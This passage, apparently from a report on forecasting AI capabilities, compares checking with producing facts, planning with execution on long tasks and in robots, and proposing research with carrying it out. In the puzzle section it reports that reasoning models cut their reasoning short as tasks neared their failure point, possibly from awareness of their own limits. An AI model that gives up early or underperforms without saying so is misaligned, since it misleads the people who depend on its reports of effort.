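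The researchers tested both abilities after every epoch, or full pass through the sentences. A model had to name the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari and, separately, judge whether a proposed cure was right. The training text contained no questions of either kind.

The score for producing is the average probability that the model gives the right answer:

U_G = P(right answer)

The score for checking combines accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones:

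U_V = (1 − α) · P(accept a right answer) + α · P(reject a wrong answer)

Here α is the share of proposed answers that are wrong. If only a tenth are wrong, a model that accepts everything scores 0.9 without knowing anything. Davidson and colleagues therefore subtract the best score available without knowledge:

U_V′ = U_V − max(α, 1 − α)

The experiments gave right and wrong answers equal weight, so α was 0.5. Guessing then scores 0 on U_V′, and perfect checking scores 0.5. Since U_G runs from 0 to 1, a forecaster has to double U_V′ before comparing it with U_G.

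All eight models got better at checking answers before they got better at producing them. The paper describes three regimes, depending on how much a model has read about a fact. With very little exposure, the model can neither check nor produce the answer. With more, it can check the answer but not produce it, and with enough it can do both. In the middle regime, models could check answers at well above chance while producing almost none correctly, so guessing doesn't explain the gap.

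One likely reason for the order is that a checker only has to choose between "true" and "false", while a producer has to get every part of an unfamiliar name right. Partial knowledge is therefore often enough to check an answer but useless for producing one. It helps a checker more when the wrong answer is implausible. As Davidson and colleagues point out, it is easier to reject "Banana" as the capital of France than "London". Their false statements paired invented cures with real diseases such as malaria, and a model might reject such a statement just because it knows how doctors treat malaria. Harder false statements could make the gap between checking and producing smaller.

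The gap usually closed as both scores approached their maximum, and it closed faster in larger models. In Phi-4 Mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, it did not close during the experiment. A catch-up date estimated from the other seven models would have been wrong for this one.

Developers could not have spotted the gap from their usual training statistic, loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Loss could fall smoothly while the gap opened, peaked and closed, so extrapolating the loss curve would not show when the lagging skill would catch up.

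#### Catching up and falling behind again

Producing can also fall behind again after it has caught up. The researchers took models that had learned the invented facts and trained them further on about 1,000 unrelated sentences based on Wikipedia. The models' ability to produce the facts collapsed, while their ability to check them declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher score, especially in larger models and those trained longer on the facts. A crossing date for this pair of skills therefore applies only to a particular model at a particular stage of training, and further training can reverse the crossing.

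The result was different when the researchers replaced the original answers with new ones and continued training. The models switched to producing the new answers, but when asked to check answers, they accepted both the new and the old, so producing had become the more reliable skill. The training text had never said that the old answers were wrong, and real news often replaces a fact without explicitly correcting the earlier version.

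Commercial models show a milder form of this. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 whether a song had held a given position on the US Billboard chart in a given week. The models were worse at rejecting a song that had held the position a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten.

### Stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

Davidson and colleagues could not control commercial models' training data, so they chose public facts that probably get different amounts of coverage. They asked about closing values of the S&P 500 share index, scores of NBA basketball games and winning numbers in the US Mega Millions lottery, from 2002 to 2024. To make the false versions, they changed the index by up to 2%, the basketball scores by up to ten points, and two of the five main lottery numbers.

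The three regimes appeared in the expected order. For older events, models often failed at both skills or could only check answers, while for recent ones they could usually do both. They reached the final regime earliest for the share index, later for basketball, and never fully for the lottery.

In one example, two people disagree about the score of an NBA game from 2013. GPT-5.4 gave the right score for about 50% of games from this period. When shown scores to check, it accepted 80% of the true ones and rejected 88% of the false ones. If the model checks both people's claims, it will accept only the true one 70% of the time, only the false one 2.4% of the time, and both or neither the rest of the time. Asking the model to judge the claims is therefore more useful than asking it for the score.

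The results fit the idea that coverage determines when each skill appears, but Davidson and colleagues assumed the amount of coverage from the topic and year instead of counting it. The three subjects also differ in other ways. A model that has learned the rough level of the share index in a given week can reject some false values even if it hasn't learned the exact closing price. Lottery numbers are random, so last week's draw doesn't help with this week's.

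#### How much of the gap is guessing?

Davidson and colleagues report the average gap across the three subjects as U_V − U_G, without correcting for guessing. The correction makes a large difference. If a model knows a share k of the facts and tosses a coin for the rest, its checking score U_V will be k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 2U_V − 1, which equals 2U_V′.

| Model | Producing | Checking, uncorrected | Checking, corrected | Gap, uncorrected | Gap, corrected |
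|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 73% | 46% | 28 points | 1 point |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 30% | 63% | 26% | 33 points | −4 points |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0% | 39% | −22% | 39 points | −22 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 83% | 66% | 18 points | 1 point |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 82% | 64% | 20 points | 2 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 67% | 34% | 31 points | −2 points |

After the correction, the average gap nearly disappears for five of the six models. The sixth, GPT-5.4 nano, has the largest uncorrected gap even though it checks answers less accurately than chance. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the gap widens in smaller models trained to imitate larger ones, but the corrected figures show no such pattern.

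The correction is crude, because models that don't know a fact may not guess evenly. It also leaves a gap in some cases, such as the 2013 basketball games, where the corrected checking score is 68%, 18 points above the producing score. That fits the three regimes, since an average over all the facts mixes facts in the middle regime with many that a model knows well or not at all.

Raising the models' reasoning effort from low to medium didn't close the gap either. Their ability to produce facts barely changed, because longer reasoning can help a model solve a sudoku but can't supply a basketball score it never learned. GPT-5.4 became more likely to accept statements whether or not they were true. It accepted 90% of true statements, up from 82%, but rejected only 61% of false ones, down from 64%.

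#### The disagreement about trivia

Song and colleagues found almost no gap between recognising and producing right answers to trivia questions. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the models had seen the facts often enough for both skills to converge. This can't be the full explanation, because the largest Qwen-2 model still answered 59% of the questions wrongly.

Part of the difference probably comes from who supplies the answers. Song and colleagues had each model check its own 128 attempts, so even a perfect checker couldn't improve the result if none of them was right. Davidson and colleagues supplied the right answer themselves and asked whether the model recognised it. A model could easily recognise a fact when shown it and still gain nothing from checking its own attempts to produce it.

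### When producing runs ahead

West, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, argued that models learn to produce expert-like work more readily than they learn to understand it. They tested understanding with selective tests, in which a model had to pick the right answer from several candidates, and interrogative tests, in which it had to answer questions about work a model had already produced.

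For text, the researchers compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with crowd workers on 13 datasets covering dialogue, summaries, common sense and other tasks. On 10 of them, at least one model beat people at producing answers but did worse than people at selecting them, and on 7 both models did. Models found selection much harder when the wrong answers were less obvious. GPT-4 picked the right summary of an article every time when the alternatives were obviously off topic, but only 19% of the time when they were nearly right. People remained accurate on both versions.

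In one example, GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends who spend years sketching designs for a house. When asked about the story, it said that only one sketched design was mentioned. The models often made such errors across the tasks, and people who read the models' texts answered the questions more accurately than the models did.

For images, Midjourney generated the pictures and separate models were tested on understanding. OpenCLIP, which matches pictures to captions, scored 100% when the wrong options were easy to rule out and about 69% when they were hard to rule out. Chatbots and other models that answered questions about Midjourney's pictures also did worse than people.

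The paradox is defined by comparison with people, which makes these results easy to misread. It holds when a model produces work at least as well as a person does but understands it less well. Suppose a person scores 80% at producing and 95% at checking, and a model scores 90% at both. The model fits the paradox even though it checks as well as it produces. With images, the models were less accurate at producing than at selecting, as intuition predicts. West and colleagues also assumed, without testing it, that average people could not match Midjourney's pictures.

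The hard summaries are better evidence that producing can be ahead of recognising in absolute terms, since crowd workers judged GPT-4's own responses highly accurate overall. But the two tasks were not equally hard, because a writer can leave a difficult distinction out of the summary, while a checker has to deal with whatever alternatives the tester chose.

### Models that both read and make images

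West and colleagues used different models to make and interpret images. Companies and researchers have since built unified models, which do both, and newer benchmarks can compare the two skills within one model.

For *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote 646 questions that a model can answer either in words or with a picture. A model might have to name the author of *One Hundred Years of Solitude* in one version and draw him in the other. Another question shows three ducks and two birds and asks the model to swap the numbers. GPT-5 mini marked the answers and agreed with human markers on 92% of a sample.

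| Type of question | GPT-Image-1, words / picture | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, words / picture | Bagel, words / picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | 96% / 68% | 95% / 63% | 88% / 59% |
| Counting | 25% / 10% | 19% / 1% | 17% / 8% |
| Following instructions | 96% / 90% | 73% / 78% | 59% / 76% |
| Reasoning | 73% / 56% | 61% / 31% | 36% / 5% |

Models usually score higher when they answer in words than when they answer with pictures, but Gemini and the open model Bagel followed instructions better with pictures. Both scores are low on counting, probably in part because general models are weak at visual perception. OpenAI's scores may come from two different systems, since the benchmark's published examples pair GPT-Image-1's pictures with text from GPT-5 mini.

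Whether the stronger model has a smaller gap depends on the type of question and on whether the gap is measured in percentage points or log-odds. On reasoning, GPT-Image-1's gap is smaller than Bagel's on both measures. On world knowledge, it is slightly smaller in percentage points (28 against 30) but larger in log-odds (2.4 against 1.7).

Wang, Chen and colleagues think the gap first widens and then narrows as models improve, because weak models fail in both words and pictures, middling models learn to answer in words first, and the best models begin to catch up in pictures. This pattern resembles the three regimes for invented facts, and if it's right, a widening gap can be an early stage of catching up. But the evidence comes from about a dozen models, each tested once, and not all of it fits the pattern. UniPic2, one of the researchers' examples of a weak model with a small gap, has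 a slightly larger overall gap than Show-o2, one of their middling models.

Their training experiment is better evidence about the order. They taught the open model Show-o altered facts, for example by relabelling microwave ovens as rice cookers, and trained understanding and picture-making separately. Understanding rose to about 80% within a few thousand training steps and then levelled off. Picture-making improved much more slowly but eventually came close to the same level. Training one skill had little effect on the other. A shared factor may lift both skills when a company builds a larger model, but here the lagging skill caught up only because it received its own training.

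#### Has the gap narrowed?

In the published benchmarks, the gap between recognising a right answer and producing one persists, and which skill leads varies. We can't tell from these benchmarks whether the gap has narrowed since 2025, because each uses different questions and scores.

In May 2025, *UniEval* found that Show-o's pictures scored 0.367 when Show-o judged them itself and 0.415 when an outside model did, which suggests that Show-o's understanding was lowering its self-judged score. In September, *RealUnify* tested 12 leading unified models and found that they struggled to use either skill, understanding or generation, to improve the other.

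Wang, Zekas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compared models' recognition and drawing on more than 31,000 individual facts about 2,000 photographs, such as the colour of a car or a person's position relative to a bench. They found that OmniGen could draw details it failed to recognise, and that Bagel understood viewpoints it could not draw. Models that scored well at both tasks did not reliably get the same facts right in both.

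*Unison* (Liu, Shuai and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of consistency by asking the same questions about a reference picture and about the model's own picture of the same scene. Some models with excellent scores on separate tests of understanding or picture-making did poorly when a task needed both. *What Generation Knows* (October 2026) still described the capability gaps as persistent.

To measure a trend, someone would have to give successive generations of models the same paired questions. The 646 questions from Wang, Chen and colleagues could work, but the commercial models in their results date from 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of how the best models of December 2026 would perform.

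### Why the results conflict

Davidson and colleagues distinguish three kinds of generation-verification gap:

- **Factual:** recognising a fact compared with recalling it. Both abilities depend on particular pieces of training text.
- **Computational:** checking a solution compared with working it out, as in sudoku. Computer scientists generally believe that some problems are much harder to solve than to check, though nobody has proved it.
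- **Aesthetic:** recognising good writing or art compared with creating it. No objective score exists, and the ability probably draws on a very wide range of training text.

Davidson and colleagues use these categories to argue that West and colleagues' results don't contradict their own, since the two teams studied different kinds of tasks. That difference is a good reason not to apply a lag measured on facts to essays or pictures. But the categories don't predict which skill will lead. In Davidson and colleagues' own examples of aesthetic gaps, recognition is ahead of production, as with a reader who admires Shakespeare but can't write like him. West and colleagues also found their paradox on some tasks with definite answers.

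The choice of comparison explains more of the conflict. Davidson and colleagues compare how well a model checks answers with how well it produces them, while West and colleagues compare the model's checking with a person's, so both can be right about the same model. The difficulty of the wrong answers explains some of the rest. Checking looks like the leading skill when wrong answers are easy to spot, but the order can reverse when they are hard to spot.

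### What a forecaster could measure in advance

For facts, the most promising measure is how much training text covers a subject. A forecaster could count how many documents in a public web archive mention each of several thousand facts, group the facts by that count, and test how well a model can check and produce the facts in each group. The results would show roughly how many mentions a model needs before it can check a fact, and how many before it can produce it.

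With those two thresholds, the catch-up date can be estimated from the growth in coverage. In a hypothetical example, if models need about 1,000 mentions to produce a fact reliably, and a subject has 250 mentions per fact, doubling every two years, the subject will reach the threshold in four years. Models will then catch up when companies next train on the new text. If coverage has stopped growing, as it probably has for most old lottery draws, models may never catch up. The thresholds would also differ between models, as Phi-4 Mini shows, and further training could reopen the gap.

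This forecast applies only to what a model remembers. A model with a search engine can look up a basketball score, so for many users, models may already have reached the threshold for producing such facts. Models with access to documents would still need to check what they find, and Davidson and colleagues did not test them.

On computational tasks, a model's score after filtering its own answers can serve as a short-term forecast of its unfiltered score after more training. Song and colleagues repeatedly trained four Qwen-1.5 models of different sizes on their own filtered answers to school mathematics problems. After one round, the two smaller models slightly exceeded their earlier filtered scores, because they had also learned to put answers in the required format. The gap between filtered and unfiltered scores fell almost to zero within two or three rounds in all four models.

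A narrowing gap can be misleading, because it also narrows if the model becomes confident in wrong answers that its checking fails to reject. Song and colleagues found that the models' answers became less varied over the rounds. Given many attempts per question, the model was less likely to get at least one right after training than before. A forecaster should therefore track the model's score for producing answers as well as the gap.

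Aesthetic tasks are the hardest to forecast because both skills depend on people's preferences. A threshold date, such as the date when readers prefer a model's work to a person's, is easier to define than a crossing date. GPT-4 had already passed that threshold for producing answers on some tasks in West and colleagues' tests, where crowd workers often preferred its responses to those written by people. The workers gave length, elegance and detail as reasons, so a forecaster would need to decide in advance whether a longer answer counts as a better one.

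## Planning a long task and carrying it out

An assistant that books flights has to decide what to compare, such as times, baggage allowances and prices, and then check each one for every flight without losing track. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) call the first part planning (deciding what steps to take and in what order) and the second part execution (carrying those steps out).

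Language models often describe correctly how to do a long task and then fail partway through it, which suggests that planning is the leading skill. Most tests can't confirm this because they score only the finished task, and a failure could come from either poor planning or poor execution. Sinha and colleagues tested execution separately by giving the model the plan.

### A running total

The model receives a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. On every turn it is given a word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. If "brick" is 12 and "cloud" is −30, the words brick, cloud, brick should produce totals of 12, −18 and −6. Because the model is given both the plan (the words) and all the knowledge it needs (the list), a wrong total is a failure of execution.

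The test measures how far a model gets when planning isn't the obstacle. It doesn't score planning, so it can't measure the gap between planning a task and carrying it out.

### From one step to a thousand

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, regardless of what happened on the other steps, and never repairs a mistake. Its chance of completing H steps without an error is p multiplied by itself H times. To find the number of steps it completes with probability s, set the two equal and take logarithms:

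p^H = s

H · ln p = ln s

H = ln s / ln p

At 99% accuracy per step, a model has even odds of completing 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has even odds of completing 693.

| Accuracy per step | Steps at even odds | Steps at 80% odds | Success on a 200-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | almost 0% |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 82% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 98% |

When a model's success rate on single steps rises from 99% to 99.9%, its success rate on a 200-step task rises from 13% to 82%. Progress can therefore look finished on a test of single steps while scores on the long task jump suddenly, as they did for complete Firefox exploits.

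A forecaster should therefore track the error rate per step, because halving it roughly doubles the number of steps a model can complete. Sinha and colleagues point out that time horizons can keep doubling every seven months while accuracy per step rises by smaller and smaller amounts. If the error rate halves every seven months, a model that can now complete 69 steps will be able to complete 1,000 in about two and a quarter years.

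An error rate close to zero is hard to measure. If a model gets 100 single steps right out of 100, its true accuracy could still be as low as 97%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With that perfect score, the model could have even odds of completing a task of 23 steps or one of 10,000. Testers therefore have to run long tasks to forecast how well a model will do on them.

The formula also predicts that the task length a model completes half the time is 3.1 times the length it completes 80% of the time, whatever its accuracy. For METR's software tasks, that ratio is about five. The steps in real tasks evidently aren't equally risky, so the formula is better for explaining sudden jumps than for predicting when they will happen.

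### What the models managed

Sinha and colleagues first tested open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, which had to answer without reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first step, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. The larger models stayed accurate for much longer than the smaller ones, although their first-step scores were about the same, so a forecaster with only those scores would have missed the difference.

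The researchers gave the leading reasoning models all the words in a single turn and searched for the longest list each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. The last column below is the accuracy per step that the formula implies.

| Model | Steps in one turn | Implied accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.990% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.948% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.942% |
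| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.814% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | over 100 | over 99.77% |

GPT-5 completed five times as many steps as Claude 4 Sonnet, and a difference of about 0.04 percentage points in accuracy per step would be enough to explain the gap. DeepSeek-V3, the version of R1 without reasoning, could not complete four steps. These numbers are rough because the researchers ran each leading model on only 20 to 50 samples.

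### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

If accuracy is constant, as the formula assumes, a 50% chance of completing fifteen steps implies an accuracy of about 95.5% per step. Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the first step was nearly perfect, well above that figure, so it must have fallen as the task went on.

Either long transcripts are harder to work from, or earlier mistakes make later ones more likely. To find out which, Sinha and colleagues edited the transcripts so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured its accuracy on turn 100.

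Both explanations were right. With a flawless transcript, the smaller models still did worse on turn 100 than on turn 1, while models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect. But even the large models' accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers in the transcript rose. The researchers call this self-conditioning. They suggest it comes from training models to predict the most likely next piece of text, since a transcript full of mistakes will probably continue with another.

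When Qwen3 models reasoned before answering, earlier mistakes no longer lowered their accuracy. They were as accurate on turn 100 after a transcript of wrong answers as after a correct one. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning had rewarded them for finishing tasks instead of for continuing a text plausibly. Another is that the software deletes a model's earlier reasoning between turns, so the model starts each turn fresh. Asking models to recheck their previous total was much less reliable, because some made new arithmetic errors while checking.

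Self-conditioning would have led forecasters to greatly overestimate how far models without reasoning could go if they applied the formula to first-step scores, and to badly underestimate the reasoning models if they extrapolated from the lengths that models without reasoning actually reached. As with mathematical proofs, a new training method narrowed the gap faster than earlier scores suggested.

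The effect probably also matters in practice. Sinha and colleagues read records of failed attempts from three tests of AI agents on more realistic tasks, and judged that 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. These estimates are subjective, because it is often unclear which step in a realistic task was wrong.

### Repairing mistakes

The formula also assumes that a model never repairs an error. If it repairs a share r of its errors, only the rest can spoil the task:

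H ≈ 0.693 / ((1 − p) · (1 − r))

When accuracy is high, this gives the task length at which a model has a 50% chance of success. A model with 99% accuracy per step that repairs 90% of its errors can complete tasks as long as those a model with 99.9% accuracy can complete if it repairs none. Better self-correction could therefore make the tasks a model can complete ten times longer at the same accuracy per step.

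Small models are a long way from that. *ReflectPO* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on two benchmarks of multi-turn software tool use, and the model made at least one error in 79% of its attempts on one and 96% on the other. On at least one of the benchmarks, it recovered from only 18.7% of its wrong steps. Recovery at that rate would lengthen the tasks it can complete by less than a quarter.

Developers can also make each step more reliable by repeating it. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) describes a model that worked through MD5, a procedure that turns a file into a short code, in 196 tool calls that each depended on earlier ones. A single wrong digit ruins the result, so a 50% chance of success would require 99.65% accuracy per call. The researchers made the arithmetic reliable by having the model do each basic operation several times and comparing the answers. If three attempts are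 each right 99% of the time, a majority vote is right 99.97% of the time, and a task the model has a 50% chance of finishing grows from 69 steps to about 2,300.

That calculation works only if the attempts fail independently. Majority voting on the running total hardly helped when Sinha and colleagues tried it, probably because a model that can't do a step without reasoning tends to get it wrong every time.

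Keeping track of the current state seems to be the weakest part of execution. Models in Sinha and colleagues' tests were almost perfect at looking up numbers and adding pairs of them, but made errors when they had to keep a running total. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) found a similar weakness by inserting blocks of extra text into a long, simple task. The interruptions disrupted a counter that the model updated at every step far more than they disrupted its handling of individual items.

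### Did long puzzles test reasoning?

A few months before the running-total experiments, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) interpreted failures on long tasks very differently in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size they could steadily increase. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A puzzle with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

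On small puzzles, models without reasoning did as well as or better than reasoning models. Reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, but on large ones both kinds scored zero. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed a general ability to solve planning problems.

Sinha and colleagues reply that the models had the right plan, because they followed it correctly for many moves before their first mistake. The step-accuracy formula shows how a small, constant error rate can look like a collapse. A model that gets 99% of moves right solves a five-disk puzzle (31 moves) 73% of the time, a seven-disk puzzle (127 moves) 28% of the time and a ten-disk puzzle (1,023 moves) almost never.

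*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, argues that the tests were flawed. Some puzzles needed more output than the models could produce. A 15-disk Tower of Hanoi solution has 32,767 moves, so the limit of 64,000 tokens would leave about two tokens per move. Other puzzles had no solution, so a model can't be blamed for failing them. One involves ferrying pairs of people across a river under certain restrictions, which is impossible for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three.

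Two other findings by Shojaee and colleagues help to decide between these readings. First, giving the models an explicit algorithm did not help them. Shojaee and colleagues count this as another weakness in reasoning, but a supplied plan should have helped if planning had been the obstacle, so the result fits a failure of execution better. Second, as puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the models began to reason less, even though they were far below their output limit. This is harder for the critics to explain, because accumulating slips would not cause it. The *Comment* suggests that models have some awareness of their own limits, which might lead them to stop early.

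Execution is the more convincing explanation for failures on the Tower of Hanoi, because every move follows from a simple rule. *LEAD* (2026) also attributes many failures on long puzzles to execution, since the plan is often trivial or already supplied. The river puzzle requires searching for a workable sequence of moves, so failures there could easily come from planning.

The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If models can't plan, the number of disks at which they collapse might not change until someone invents a new method. If they make occasional slips, that number will rise as the error rate falls, but slowly, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. A model whose error rate halved every seven months would gain only one disk in that time.

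### Knowing the right choice and not making it

Execution can also fail on a single step. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues had Google's Gemma 2 models choose repeatedly among options with unknown average rewards. A good player sometimes tries an option that has given lower rewards so far, in case its true average is higher.

The 27-billion-parameter model reasoned correctly 87% of the time. When it did, it took the best action only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it took the greedy action, the one that had given the highest reward so far. Schmied and colleagues call this the knowing-doing gap. The model both reasoned correctly and took the best action in about 18% of cases (87% × 21%).

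The formula for accumulating errors can't explain this gap, since the model had just written down the right answer. Fine-tuning the models with reinforcement learning narrowed the gap, which is more evidence that the lag between these skills depends on what developers train for. Gemma 2 dates from 2024, so its percentages are a poor guide to current models.

### Planning and movement in robots

With robots, researchers can often score planning and execution separately. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes SayCan, a Google system that combined a language model with a set of skills the robot had already learned, such as picking up a sponge. The language model rated how useful each skill would be as the next step, and a second model estimated the robot's chance of performing that skill from where it was. The system multiplied the two numbers, carried out the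 skill with the highest result and repeated the process until the task was done.

On 101 kitchen tasks, SayCan chose a correct sequence of skills 84% of the time and completed the task 74% of the time, so it completed about 88% of the tasks it had planned correctly. The 10-point gap was small partly because Ahn and colleagues had chosen skills that the robot already performed well.

General-purpose models can now also produce the movements themselves, though until recently they did it badly. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested several models in July. When the models moved a robot arm directly, they completed between 0% and 5.5% of kitchen tasks. They did much better when they could supervise a pretrained controller, and the gap was widening because this high-level control was improving faster than direct control.

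Elicitation made some of the difference. Giving Claude Mythos Preview a cursor to query the distance to a point in the camera image raised its success rate on ten tasks from 6% to 32%. Planning also wasn't reliably ahead of execution. One test required models to read a map and write out all the robot's movements in advance. Neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 succeeded once on the harder courses, even after 20 practice runs.

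*Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, September 2026) compared direct control by GPT-6 Astra with control by π0.5, a model trained on robot movements. It also combined the two, with Astra approving or correcting the movements that π0.5 proposed.

| Simulated test | Astra alone | π0.5 alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| One arm, mostly picking and placing | 98% | 36% | 92% |
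| Two arms, longer and more delicate tasks | 26% | 16% | 48% |
| Robot hands with fingers (score out of 100) | 17 | 44 | 62 |

On simple picking and placing, Astra needed no help with movement. With fingered hands, Astra did worse than π0.5 when each worked alone, but its corrections raised π0.5's score by 17 points and made up only 12% of the steps. Astra's judgement about what to do next was useful even on tasks where it controlled the fingers poorly. This is the clearest sign in these results that its planning was more advanced than its execution.

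These scores don't measure speed, because the simulation pauses while the model reasons. In one walking test, 30 seconds of movement took 250 calls to Astra at about 40 seconds each, or nearly three hours of waiting. The date when robots become useful therefore depends on models getting faster as well as more accurate.

#### November 2026

On 10 November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's newest model for controlling robots. According to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), a Chinese report on the release, the model succeeded 93% of the time at closing the lid of a toolbox and 52% of the time at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. An earlier model scored 0% on both tasks, so extending a trend line from its scores would not have predicted either result.

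The company also tried the model on Mercedes-Benz production lines, where a humanoid robot picked out metal brackets and sorted them into containers. Another model tracked the overall job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports a 96% success rate. Google DeepMind published one score for the pair, so outsiders can't tell which skill caused the failures. It also did not disclose the number of trials. If 96% is the rate for a single part, the step-accuracy formula gives the robot about a 50% chance of handling 17 parts in a row without a mistake.

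Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested general-purpose models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes. It was perfect at playing a given melody on a toy piano and at adding numbers on an abacus, both of which require working something out before moving. On household chores, execution is still far behind planning. Loading a dishwasher requires almost no planning, but the models got only five dishes into the rack in 90 episodes, and none finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

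It may not stay there for long. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that in tests by the company XDOF on real two-armed robots, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time across 16 tasks, compared with 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. The newer model also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts.

*The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by the robot-model evaluation company Playground, reports that the best system had made no measurable progress on precision tasks in the year to August, but that its odds of success rose 21-fold over the next three months. A forecaster relying on the trend in August could have been badly misled. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) gives a sense of how low the starting point was. GPT-6 Astra led its ranking of 43 systems in September but succeeded at only 4% of the precision tasks.

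Playground now calculates that the top system will complete nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot benchmark within a year if the pace since September holds. This forecast is based on about three months of data. Playground's overall index of robot capability rose 2.4-fold in the year to August and has since doubled about every five weeks. Another tenfold gain would take about four months at the recent pace and more than two and a half years at the earlier one.

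## Proposing research ideas and carrying out research

In 2024, language models seemed better at proposing research projects than at carrying them out. By 2026, several studies suggested the opposite. Models could write the code and run the experiments, but this rarely produced research worth publishing. If both findings are right, the leading skill has become the lagging one, though part of this apparent reversal comes from the 2024 test, which overrated the models' ideas.

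### Ideas that looked better on paper

Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford University collected research ideas from 49 people who study language models and from an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Experts scored the ideas without knowing where each came from. For novelty, they gave the AI ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 and the human ideas 4.84.

An idea that sounds new may not work. In a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned each of 43 researchers one idea to carry out. Of these ideas, 24 came from AI and 19 from people. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on experiments and a short paper, and could change details but not the core method. Another 58 experts reviewed the results blind.

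| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas before | AI ideas after | Human ideas before | Human ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas also ended up with lower scores on all four, but 43 projects are too few to show that this final difference isn't due to chance.

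People carried out all the ideas, so the results don't show that models have good ideas and execute them badly, as the paper's title might suggest. People also seem to have carried out both kinds of idea equally well. Reviewers gave both groups an average of 3.58 out of 5 for code quality, and nearly equal marks for staying faithful to the original idea. The two studies therefore measured one skill, proposing ideas, in two ways, and the first study's scores were too high.

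The reviewers' comments help explain why. Reviewers who had only a description often assumed the method would work, while those who had the results could see that a method barely beat a simple alternative or that the planned experiments left out obvious comparisons. The AI ideas were also too ambitious for a small project. One proposed that native speakers of several languages rate a model's answers, which reviewers found exciting, but the researcher who carried it out used an AI model to rate them instead, and a reviewer objected. Researchers replaced human evaluation in this way for six AI ideas and no human ideas, but leaving out those six did not change the conclusions.

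Ratings before and after execution were mostly weakly correlated. Among the AI ideas, those rated more exciting beforehand tended to be rated less exciting after someone had tried them. A forecaster who plotted the earlier ratings for successive models might therefore be measuring how appealing the ideas sound. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) reports a similar problem when a judge compared 26 pairs of written ideas. In ten pairs, the judge preferred an untested rewrite to the version the researchers had carried out. Some of those rewrites might have worked better, but no one could tell from the text alone.

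### Six days on an unpublished question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, had AI agents carry out entire research projects. The projects started from the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One question was about the personas that language models can adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when new data differ too much from the data that a certain kind of model has seen.

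For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate credit for computing. One of the original researchers on each question then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would. On a scale from 1 to 6, one paper got a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The engineering went much better. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents. People fixed one software bug, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable rewrite, but they did none of the research engineering.

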